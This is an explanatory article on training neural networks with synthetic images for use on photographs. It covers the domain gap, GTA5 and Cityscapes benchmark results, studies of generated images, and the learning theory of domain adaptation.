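# Training neural networks on synthetic images for use on real ones: the domain gap and features that ignore an image's origin

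## Synthetic images, photographs and how the gap between them is measured

Synthetic training images are made by a computer program instead of a camera, and engineers use them to teach neural networks to find and name things in photographs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples, which come with the answers attached. These examples are cheap to make on a computer and expensive to collect and label by hand. However, a network trained on synthetic images usually does much worse on photographs than on new synthetic images. Researchers call this the domain gap, and they use the term for both the difference between the two kinds of image and the resulting loss of accuracy. Many remedies try to make the network ignore an image's origin,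 meaning whether the image is synthetic or real.

### Where the images come from, and why people use them

The older way to make a synthetic image is to render it. Someone builds three-dimensional models of the objects and their surroundings, and a program computes what a virtual camera would record. Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, notes that the modelling is still mostly manual but has to be done only once. The program can then produce any number of images, along with depth maps, stereo pairs and video clips. The newer way is to use a generative model, a network trained on a huge collection of pictures to produce new ones, often from a typed description such as "a bus on a wet street at night". The description also serves as a label, but an imprecise one, because it does not mark which pixels belong to the bus and sometimes the picture has no bus in it.

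The main advantage of synthetic images is that they come with labels. Labelling photographs by hand is slow, most clearly in semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or sky. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report that annotating and checking a single street photograph took more than an hour and a half on average. For photographs in bad weather, Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report 3.3 hours in *DAFormer*. A renderer has to work out which object each pixel shows before it can colour that pixel, so the label already exists.

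Makers of commercial games do not publish this information, but Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) found a way to recover it in *Playing for Data*. They inserted a small program between the game Grand Theft Auto V and the graphics hardware and recorded every fortieth frame together with the drawing commands behind it. Each patch on the screen combines a mesh (the shape), a texture (the picture on the surface) and a shader (the code that computes its appearance), and many of these combinations recur from frame to frame. When a person clicked on a patch and chose "sidewalk", the software gave the same label to every patch with that combination in all the other frames. It also learned rules, for instance that a certain car mesh always belongs to a car. The team labelled 24,966 frames in 49 hours, about 7 seconds a frame, and estimated that the usual methods would have taken at least 12 person-years.

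Nikolenko gives two further reasons for using synthetic data. Synthetic images can supply cases that a real collection has too few of. Synthetic data can also help with privacy, since law and confidentiality can make real records in medicine or finance unavailable, and artificial ones may be used instead.

### The parts of a network

Most networks for recognising images have two parts. The feature extractor, or encoder, turns the image into a vector of numbers called its features. The classifier, usually much smaller, turns the features into a probability for each class. In segmentation, each small region of the image has its own feature vector and its own prediction. If $F$ is the feature extractor and $C$ is the classifier, the network's output for an image $x$ is $C(F(x))$.

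A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class $y$. If the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. For segmentation one adds up the losses of all the pixels.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: it shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training repeats one small step many times,

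$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

which moves each weight $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. The computer works out the gradient backwards, starting at the loss and passing through the classifier into the feature extractor. It follows that a second loss attached to the same features, for example one about the image's origin, will also reshape them, and many methods for closing the domain gap rely on exactly this.

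Batch normalization needs a little more care, because it behaves differently in training and in use. Networks train on small groups of images, or batches. For each feature channel, a batch normalization layer computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the current batch, and then rescales every value $a$:

$$a' = \gamma \, \frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights that the network learns and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In use there may be only a single photograph and no batch, so the layer falls back on running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ that it stored during training. If all the training images were synthetic, those stored numbers describe synthetic images.

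### Source, target and the ways of training

The source domain is the labelled data a network learns from, and the target domain is the data it has to work on. Here the source is normally synthetic images and the target is photographs, but the terms also apply when both are photographs, as when a network is trained on photographs of Berlin for use in Tokyo.

A network can be trained on synthetic images alone (synthetic-only training) or on synthetic and real images together (mixed training). Richter and colleagues used mixed training with CamVid, a small set of labelled street photographs. A network trained on CamVid alone scored 65.0 on the measure explained below, and adding the game frames raised the score to 68.9.

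Unsupervised domain adaptation lies between the two. The network gets labelled source images and unlabelled target images, which suits cases where photographs are plentiful but annotators are scarce. In *OMUDA*, Ou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write the two sets as $\{(x_s, y_s)\}$ and $\{x_t\}$ and require both domains to share the same classes. Domain generalization is stricter, since the network must work on a target domain without getting any images from it during training.

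Networks described as "synthetic-only" have usually been trained on photographs too. Most of the networks in the experiments below started from weights trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They learned general visual features from those photographs before learning the task from synthetic images.

### GTA5 and Cityscapes

To measure the gap, researchers train a network on synthetic images and test it on photographs. They then train a second network of the same design on labelled photographs from the target domain, test it on the same photographs as the first, and compare the two results. The second network is called the oracle because it had the labels that the first one lacked.

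The usual source is the set of 24,966 game frames known as GTA5, and the usual target is Cityscapes, which Cordts and colleagues collected from a car driving through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, from spring to autumn and never in heavy rain or snow. They labelled 5,000 of the photographs in fine detail and divided these by city into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They have not released the test labels, so nearly all results in this field are measured on the 500 validation photographs.

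The score is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels that the network correctly assigned to the class, $FP$ those it assigned wrongly, and $FN$ those it missed. Suppose a bus covers 1,000 pixels, and the network marks 800 pixels as bus and is right about 600 of them. Its IoU is 600 / (600 + 200 + 400), or 50%. The mIoU is the average over the 19 Cityscapes classes, so trains count for as much as roads although they cover far fewer pixels. Zero is not the realistic floor. Cordts and colleagues found that guessing the most common label at each position, without looking at the image, already earns roughly 10.

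On this scale DeepLab-v2, a segmentation network from the mid-2010s, scores 37.1 on Cityscapes after training on GTA5 alone, according to the comparison in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The feature extractor is ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers. The score is an average, and results vary widely by class. Vegetation scores 82.5 and building 69.3, while sidewalk scores 15.6 and train 0.1.

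The same network, DeepLab-v2 with ResNet-101, scored 65.1 when trained on Cityscapes labels in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (Tsai, Hung and colleagues, 2018). That paper also reports 36.6 for training on GTA5 alone. Because both runs came from one laboratory, 36.6 is a fairer figure than 37.1 to compare with 65.1, though the gap is about 28 points either way. A supervised DeepLab-v2 in *SemiDAViL* (2025) reaches 66.1, so the upper figure is not specific to one laboratory.

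The gap also varies with the network. Hoyer and colleagues trained several networks both ways, averaging each score over three random seeds, and DeepLab-v2 had a considerably larger gap.

| Network | Trained on GTA5 | Trained on Cityscapes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab-v2, Tsai and colleagues | 36.6 | 65.1 | 28.5 |
| DeepLab-v2, Hoyer and colleagues | 34.3 | 72.1 | 37.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, Hoyer and colleagues | 31.0 | 75.6 | 44.6 |
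| SegFormer, Hoyer and colleagues | 45.6 | 76.4 | 30.8 |

Part of the disagreement over DeepLab-v2 comes from the training recipe. Hoyer and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually at the start, and this change alone lifted their Cityscapes-trained score from 67.4 to 72.1. The synthetic-only score varied by about 2 points between random seeds, so differences of a point or two between papers mean very little. The table also shows that a network's score with real labels does not reliably predict its score without them. DeepLabV3+ beat DeepLab-v2 by 3.5 points when both were trained on photographs, but did no better, perhaps slightly worse, when both were trained on images from the game. SegFormer is a transformer, a newer design that computes its features by comparing regions of the image with one another. It was the only one of the three whose score fell clearly less when training moved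 from photographs to the game. Newer networks with more extensive pretraining have since reached about 65 from GTA5 alone, according to the comparisons in *VFM-UDA++* (2025).

Two other datasets are common. SYNTHIA consists of driving scenes rendered from a virtual city. Its usual subset has 9,400 images and shares 16 classes with Cityscapes, and some papers score only 13 of them, so its results are not directly comparable with those from GTA5. VisDA, from a 2017 competition, tests whole-image classification. Its source is about 152,000 renderings of 3D models in 12 classes, and its usual target is about 55,000 photographs.

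### What else the difference contains

Rendering accounts for only part of the 28-point gap, because the source and target images also differ in other ways. For example, the streets in GTA5 imitate Los Angeles, while most Cityscapes images show German cities.

A synthetic dataset's domain gap depends on the real dataset chosen as the target, so changing the target can change which synthetic dataset works best. *RealDriveSim* (2025) trained the same SegFormer network on several synthetic driving datasets in turn. The new RealDriveSim images gave clearly better results than GTA5 on Cityscapes, but GTA5 did better on BDD100K, a set of American street photographs.

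Tsai and colleagues provide a more direct check, because they also ran an experiment without synthetic images. They trained their network on Cityscapes and tested it on 13 classes in photographs of other cities. It scored 50.9 on Rome, 48.2 on Rio de Janeiro, 47.7 on Tokyo and 46.5 on Taipei. The same kind of network scores 71.7 on those classes in Cityscapes' own validation photographs, so moving to another set of photographs lowered the score by 21 to 25 points. Training on SYNTHIA instead of Cityscapes lowers the score on Cityscapes by 33 points, from 71.7 to 38.6.

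The two drops are not strictly comparable. Each of the four cities had only 100 labelled test images, and a different group labelled them, possibly drawing sidewalk boundaries differently. Nobody trained an oracle on labels from these cities, so some of the loss may come from harder scenes rather than the change of domain. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that origin accounts for the whole gap between GTA5 and Cityscapes. A method that removed every trace of an image's origin would still leave the differences between the cities in the training and test images.

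## How synthetic images differ from photographs

A frame from GTA5 differs from a Cityscapes photograph in how it looks, which researchers call the appearance gap, and in what it shows, which they call the content gap. *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images* (Rüter, 2026) counts colours, textures, materials and the shortcomings of the rendering program as appearance. Content covers which objects occur, how often, and in how many variants. For example, going from GTA5's Los Angeles to the German streets of Cityscapes changes the content.

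The two gaps need different remedies, and a single score on photographs is not enough to tell which one is responsible for a network's errors. The most useful experiments therefore hold one gap constant while changing the other.

### Rendered images

Camera sensors add random noise to every photograph, while renderers add none unless programmed to. Rüter reports that one measure of noise can distinguish KITTI, a set of German street photographs, from Virtual KITTI, its rendered imitation. One group whose work he reviews concluded from objects' silhouettes that games render the outlines of people and cars realistically, but not their textures. Rendered images may also have incorrect shadows and overly sharp edges, which people easily overlook. In Rüter's own experiments, randomly changing the colours of the training images clearly improved networks' performance on photographs, so colour was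 probably part of the gap too.

Researchers disagree about how much realism matters. Some of the researchers Rüter cites see strong evidence that it does, while others found that a game's graphics settings made little difference. A third group matched the content of their synthetic images to the real ones as closely as they could, but performance still dropped, which they attributed to differences in appearance.

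The most common weakness in the content of synthetic images is a lack of variety. One simulation for detecting vehicles from drones contained 80 car models, while the photographs in the test set showed 2,700 vehicles.

Rendering takes little effort, so an obvious response to the domain gap is to render more images. Tang and Jia tested how much this helps in *A New Benchmark* (2023). They used ten object classes found in both VisDA and a public collection of 3D models. For each training image, their program picked a model, gave it a random surface material, chose a random light and camera position, and pasted the result onto a random background. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from the same family as ResNet-101, from scratch, so it had never learned from photographs. They never used the same rendered image twice in training.

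On new rendered images the network was right 98.19% of the time, and on VisDA's photographs 25.04%, where blind guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. Cropping the training images and changing their colours at random raised the figure for photographs to 42.82%, at a cost of two points on rendered images. Neither of the two standard ways of improving a network closed the gap:

- **More data.** Tang and Jia doubled the training set repeatedly, up to 12.8 million images. Accuracy on rendered images became nearly perfect, while the gain on photographs had almost vanished over the last four sizes.
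- **A larger network.** With a different design they went from 18 million weights to 207 million. Accuracy rose by less at each step.

They sum this up as "no more benefits", which is slightly too strong, since the gains in their results shrink toward zero. They also ran everything with one random seed, and training from scratch is a harsh test. When they started from ImageNet weights and trained on VisDA's own renderings, the network reached 57.10% on the photographs. The limit therefore depends on what the network learned beforehand, but rendering more images of the same kind did not raise it.

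For a second experiment in the same paper, Tang and Jia isolated the effect of variety. They fixed one property of the scene at a time, rendered 120,000 training images, and tested on rendered images in which everything varied. The training and test images came from the same renderer, so no camera or sensor was involved.

| Property held fixed in training | Accuracy on fully varied rendered images |
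|---|---|
| None | 87.6 |
| Light (position or range) | 86.5 to 87.1 |
| Distance to the object | 68.8 to 80.8 |
| Surface material | 50.3 to 79.6 |
| Camera position | 24.6 to 33.8 |
| Background (left out altogether) | 17.7 |

A network trained only on objects seen from one side, or only on objects against an empty background, lost more than 50 points in tests that used no photographs. No serious dataset is this narrow, so these losses are upper limits. They still show that missing variety can produce a gap as large as those usually blamed on unrealistic images. Lighting, which takes much of the effort in realistic rendering, hardly mattered in these tests.

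### Generated images and the photographs behind them

The photographs that a generative model learned from are a natural standard for judging its images. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model from 2022, learned from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned pictures from the web, so its images cannot contain more information about the world than that collection does. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether searching the collection for suitable photographs would be better than generating images.

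They used five classification tasks, including ImageNet and a set of aircraft types. For each task they built one training set by prompting Stable Diffusion and another by retrieving pictures from LAION-2B. They retrieved a picture if its caption contained the class name, or if the picture or caption was close to the class name in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. From both sets they kept the 30% of pictures in each class that best fitted their label, then continued training a CLIP image encoder on one set or the other.

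Training on retrieved photographs worked as well as or better than training on generated images in every comparison. On aircraft, a simple linear classifier trained on the original encoder's features reached 64.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 68.7% after the encoder was trained on 139,000 generated images, and to 82.7% after it was trained on 139,000 retrieved photographs. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. On ImageNet, training on generated images sometimes made the encoder worse. Adding generated images to the full set of retrieved aircraft photographs also lowered accuracy.

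To find out why, Geng and colleagues added a controlled amount of random noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting hybrids keep the subject and layout of the photograph but have the generator's blurs and distortions. On aircraft, any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy held up until the noise reached about half strength. Even at half strength, the hybrids did significantly better than images that Stable Diffusion had made from a prompt.

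This generator's images therefore show both gaps, and how much appearance matters depends on the task. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. This error could count toward either gap, because the picture looks like an airliner but not like the type in its label. Such details matter less for telling a cat from a flute. More heavily treated hybrids, with the engines already damaged, still did better than the fully generated pictures. Geng and colleagues suspect that the natural composition of the original photographs was responsible.

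### Newer generators, worse training images

Geng and colleagues could test only early versions of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern generator had public training data. Generators have since become far more realistic, but Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that the gap had widened. For 200 ImageNet classes, they generated 500 images per class with each of thirteen openly available text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, giving 100,000 images per model. They trained a ResNet-50 on each model's images and tested it on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. A network trained on the same number of real photographs scored 73.0%.

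The table shows nine of the thirteen generators, each prompted with only the class name. The third column gives the network's accuracy on new images from the generator that supplied its training data. The last column comes from a separate test with an object detector. It gives average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well the detector finds objects and draws boxes around them.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on the same generator's images | Detection AP on photographs |
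|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0 | – | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2023) | 30.5 | 51.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5 | 83.2 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 | 11.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (2024) | 38.9 | 94.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large (2024) | 28.2 | 77.6 | – |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 | 6.5 |
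| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 | 3.1 |

The oldest generator gave the best training data and the newest the worst, although Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both models from 2023. The trend also held for three other network designs and for segmentation, where the mIoU fell from 75.2 with real photographs to 49.3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6 with Qwen-Image. Generators that scored higher on tests of how well a picture matches its prompt tended to give worse training data.

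Three further sets of experiments looked for the cause: one compared shape with texture, one compared coarse with fine detail, and one measured variety.

To test shape, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used another network to estimate a depth map for each image, which records only how far away each point is and so keeps outlines and layout but not colour or texture. To test texture, they used BagNet, a classifier that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot detect the shape of anything larger. In each test, they compared a network trained on synthetic images with one trained on photographs in the same form. The gap between the two was smaller with depth maps than with ordinary images, and larger with small patches. Generated pictures have fairly good shapes and poor textures, much as Rüter describes for games.

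The second set rests on spatial frequency. Low frequencies are the broad, smooth changes across an image, and high frequencies are the edges and fine texture. In photographs the strength $S$ of each frequency $f$ falls off roughly as

$$S(f) \propto f^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ a positive constant. In 2023 Corvi and colleagues showed that diffusion models, the family to which these generators belong, depart from this pattern and often put too much into the high frequencies. Such traces are invisible to most viewers, though networks can pick up on differences of this sort. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, built a classifier that was almost always right on images from four current generators and almost always wrong on the matching photographs, which it could only do by telling them apart.

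Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained networks on images with only the low or only the high frequencies left in. Low-frequency images gave results close to those with full images, and the gap to real data was larger for high-frequency images. (Their description of the method swaps the two filters, so that the "high-pass" filter keeps the lowest fifth of the frequencies. The rest of the paper uses the terms in the normal sense, and its results only make sense that way.)

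Most of these generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a component called an autoencoder turns into pixels. The autoencoder is one source of the damage, and its effect is easy to isolate. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and restored their real photographs with the autoencoders of three generators, without generating anything, and trained on the result.

| Real photographs passed through | All frequencies | High only | Low only |
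|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Flux's autoencoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

Compression alone lowers the score by about 14 points when only fine detail is available, but by only about 3 points on normal images, where the total loss is 27 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 63 with Qwen-Image. Compression cannot explain the decline over time either, because the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux did equally well, while networks trained on the two generators' images scored 45.5 and 19.3 respectively. The rest of the generator may well damage texture further, but a fall this large suggests that content is the main cause.

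To measure variety, the team used density and coverage, two quantities that Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020. Both start from the features of $N$ real images and $M$ generated ones, here computed with CLIP. Around each real image $i$, draw a ball $B_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. If $y_j$ are the generated images, then

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_j \in B_i\,], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,\text{some } y_j \in B_i\,],$$

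where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Density is high when generated images land where real ones crowd together. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby. Suppose there are 100 photographs of goldfish and $k$ is 5, and a generator makes 100 nearly identical goldfish that all fall where the balls of the same ten photographs overlap. Density is then 100 × 10 / (5 × 100) = 2, twice what a perfect generator would get, and coverage is only 10%.

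Many of the poor generators had high density and low coverage. Others, such as Stable Diffusion XL, were low on both, so their images lay away from the photographs. Networks trained on synthetic images did better on photographs when coverage was higher and density lower.

The transfer results are consistent with this. A network trained on photographs recognised the generated images comparatively well, while a network trained on generated images did badly on photographs. This was not a simple failure to learn, since the network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 97.9% on more of them (third column of the table). Each picture is a good example of its class, but the set leaves out most of the ways the class can appear. The newer models tend to place the object in the centre, in front of a blurred or plain background, and a model that follows prompts closely is unlikely to vary this much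 when given the prompt "goldfish" 500 times.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences and used these captions as prompts. This increased coverage, most of all for the newer generators. It improved shapes and low frequencies but had little effect on textures and high frequencies. The team treats this as a best case because the captions require the real photographs that synthetic data is meant to replace.

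### Why newer generators can also do better

*What Makes Synthetic Data Effective in Image Segmentation* (May 2026) seems to contradict all this. Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained networks on 2,975 generated street scenes and tested them on the Cityscapes validation photographs. The three generators that appear in both studies rank in the opposite order.

| Generator | Adamkiewicz and colleagues: accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Zhang and colleagues: mIoU on Cityscapes |
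|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 38.9 | 64.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 28.2 | 65.03 |
| Flux | 19.3 | 66.56 |

The most likely explanation is the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had language models write detailed captions of real training photographs and gave every generator the same ones. A typical caption lists the road markings, the parked cars, the fence and the colour of the sky. The prompts supply the variety, so following them closely becomes an advantage. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that newer generators improve with detailed prompts, so the studies agree on this point.

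Zhang and colleagues compared short prompt templates with long captions. With templates such as "a photo of a car in urban scene", Flux images contained 11 objects on average and led to an mIoU of 61.81. With the long captions, they contained 22 objects and led to 66.56. Stable Diffusion 3.5 large gained even more, from 59.22 to 65.03. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to richer scenes. However, the captions describe Cityscapes' own training photographs, so they also add the layouts and objects of German streets. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of crowded scenes from the effect of resembling the target images.

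The labels differ as well. In the ImageNet classification experiment, the label is the class name in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues labelled their images with a network trained on real, hand-labelled photographs, so their labels carry knowledge that a purely synthetic pipeline would lack. This probably raised all their scores, but it is a poor explanation for the reversed order, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues also used a separate network to label their images for detection and segmentation, and the newer generators still did worse.

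The segmentation study also covers a narrower range of generators, all from 2024 or 2025, so it has no counterpart to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Larger generators did not always do better. Sana 1.5, with 4.8 billion weights, scored lower on Cityscapes (60.61) than Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, with 2.5 billion. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, all five generators scored within 1.4 points of one another, and the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 came just behind the medium one.

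The study does support the finding about fine detail. Zhang and colleagues compared Flux with a variant adjusted to preserve high frequencies. They gave both the same prompts, and the images contained almost the same number of objects. The variant raised the mIoU from 66.56 to 68.17, about a third of the gain from long captions. This again suggests that content is the larger part of the problem, at least for generators of this quality.

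### Generating more images, or better ones

A generator can produce more images than the real dataset contains, which might make up for their lower quality. But simply adding images brings diminishing returns, as Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. They steered the generator toward examples that were still difficult for the network being trained. On the full ImageNet task, they needed 8 times fewer generated images than earlier methods and got better accuracy. On a subset of 100 classes, they needed 3.4 times fewer.

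The strongest result for generated images comes from Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*. They trained a generator on the 130,000 photographs of the 100-class subset. Its input was the feature vector of a real photograph, rather than a caption or class name. The vectors were computed by DINOv2, a large network pretrained on many unlabelled images. Varying the random starting noise produced many new pictures from each vector. A ResNet-50 trained only on generated images reached 69.40% accuracy on photographs when the generated set was as large as the real one, against 77.26% when trained on the real images. With four times as many generated images, it reached 79.26%. With images from an otherwise similar generator that received only the class label, accuracy never exceeded 68.5%.

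This result goes further than anything Geng and colleagues saw, because the generated images beat the photographs the generator was trained on. It does not answer their question, though, because DINOv2 learned from far more than those 130,000 photographs, and Karthikeyan and colleagues did not try retrieving more real images from a larger collection. The margin over real data also depends on a plain training recipe. When they trained on the real photographs with Mixup, a standard technique that blends pairs of training images, the network reached 81.58% without any generated images.

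## What low error on synthetic images guarantees about photographs

Tang and Jia's network was right on 98% of new renderings and 25% of photographs, so low error on synthetic images guarantees nothing by itself. Theorists have worked out what else has to hold. Most of them start from a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for tasks with two possible labels, such as "car" and "no car":

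$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) \;+\; \lambda .$$

Here $h$ is the trained classifier, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target images it gets wrong. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all classifiers that training could have produced. For a neural network of a given design, it contains one classifier for every possible setting of the weights.

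The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is easy to measure. Suppose it is 2%.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares the two kinds of image through the disagreements between classifiers. Take any two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ from $\mathcal{H}$ and count how often they give different answers, once on synthetic images and once on photographs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

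$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| \Pr_{S}[h \neq h'] - \Pr_{T}[h \neq h'] \Big| .$$

If the pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate differs most between the two kinds of image disagrees on 5% of synthetic images and 25% of photographs, the divergence is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, and half of it adds 20 percentage points to the bound.

Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest combined error on synthetic images and photographs. The joint error $\lambda$ is the sum of its two error rates. If $h^*$ is wrong on 1% of synthetic images and 3% of photographs, $\lambda$ is 4%.

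The bound then comes to 2 + 20 + 4 = 26%. It holds because $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is on at most 2 + 1 = 3% of synthetic images. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on at most 3 + 20 = 23% of photographs. Since $h^*$ is itself wrong on 3% of photographs, $h$ is wrong on at most 26%, and its real error could be far lower.

Anyone who estimates the divergence from a sample has to add a further term for sampling error,

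$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled images of each kind, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set $\mathcal{H}$ is. A linear classifier working on 1,600 numbers has a VC dimension of 1,601. Even for so simple a classifier, getting this term below 10 points takes nearly 100 million images of each kind, and modern networks are far more flexible. Researchers therefore use the bound as a guide to what matters and rarely try to compute it.

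### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Nobody can check every pair of classifiers, so Ben-David and colleagues replaced the search with a training task. Label every source image 0 and every target image 1, and train a domain classifier to tell them apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the usual recipe: train on one part of the images, measure the error rate $e$ on the rest, and compute the proxy A-distance

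$$\hat d_{\mathcal{A}} = 2(1 - 2e).$$

A domain classifier that can only guess has $e = 0.5$, so the distance is 2(1 − 1) = 0. One that is wrong on 1% of images gives 2(1 − 0.02) = 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. The bound includes half this distance, 0.98, so it allows an error of at least 98% on photographs, while random guessing on the same two-class task gives 50%. To keep half the distance under 10 percentage points, the domain classifier has to be wrong more than 45% of the time.

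The estimate of the divergence can only be too low, because a better domain classifier might find differences that the first one missed. Ben-David and colleagues point out that even the best one gives only a lower limit on the divergence in the bound. An error of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two sets of images are alike, while an error of 0.01 is strong evidence that the bound is useless for classifiers as flexible as the domain classifier.

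A classifier can still be useful when the bound on its error is too loose to guarantee anything. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training a classifier on one type of product and using it to judge whether reviews of clothing were favourable. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing. Yet training on more distant types of product led to higher error on clothing, as the theory suggests, so the distance was still useful for ranking them. Ganin and colleagues later built a training method on this distance, in which the feature extractor learns features that keep the domain classifier from telling the two domains apart.

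### Why unlabelled photographs cannot settle the matter

The joint error $\lambda$ is a problem because measuring it takes labelled photographs, and anyone with enough of those could train on them instead. $\lambda$ need not be small, even though a car has the same label in a game and on a street. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses a very simple construction to show what happens when $\lambda$ is large.

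Suppose 2,000 points lie at equal distances along a line, alternating between target and source, with a target point leftmost. Source points have label 0 and target points have label 1. Each classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is a cut-off that labels everything to its left 1 and everything to its right 0. Two cut-offs disagree on the stretch between them, where the numbers of source and target points differ by at most one, so the divergence is at most 2 × 1/1,000 = 0.002. Each point has one fixed label, so the two domains never give the same point different labels. But the classifier that answers 0 everywhere is right on every source point and wrong on every target point. The bound still holds because no cut-off does well on both domains, which makes $\lambda$ 0.999.

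They then proved a more general result, which covers any learning method that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Neither a small divergence nor a small $\lambda$ is enough on its own to guarantee success, even if both domains follow the same labelling rule. The proof constructs two possible target domains with the same images and opposite labels, so the method cannot tell them apart however many unlabelled images it receives. Whatever classifier it returns, the error rates on the two domains add up to 100%, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

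This applies to all unsupervised domain adaptation. These methods can work very well, but their success depends on an assumption about labels that cannot be confirmed from unlabelled photographs. Training a feature extractor to hide an image's origin may even increase $\lambda$.

### Whether the synthetic images cover the real ones

Odunlami and colleagues assume that an image has the same label probabilities whether a camera or a program made it, which removes the disagreement about labels. They again consider two labels. Whether training on synthetic images comes with a guarantee then depends on which images each source can produce.

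The best case is full coverage, where every kind of image that occurs among photographs also occurs among the synthetic images, however rarely. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the usual guarantees of learning theory then carry over. If the network design can represent the true label probabilities, the upper bound on excess error (the error above the lowest achievable) shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ synthetic training images, the same rate as when training on photographs.

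The guarantee is weaker by a constant factor that depends on how unevenly the synthetic images cover the real ones. If no kind of image is more than nine times as common among photographs as among synthetic images, the proof makes the guarantee at most three times worse (the square root of nine). If this ratio has no limit but is rarely very large, the rate itself can fall to something like $n^{-1/8}$. Halving the guaranteed excess error then takes 256 times as many images instead of 16.

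Odunlami and colleagues tested this case with points in a plane. The "real" points lay in a ring, and the "synthetic" points filled a disk that contained the ring. They trained small networks on either set, with 100 random seeds each, and tested them on real points. The median network learned about equally fast from both. But with few training points, results from synthetic training varied much more between runs, because the number of training points that fell in the ring varied by chance. They conclude that people should plan to use many more synthetic images than real ones, which is usually feasible.

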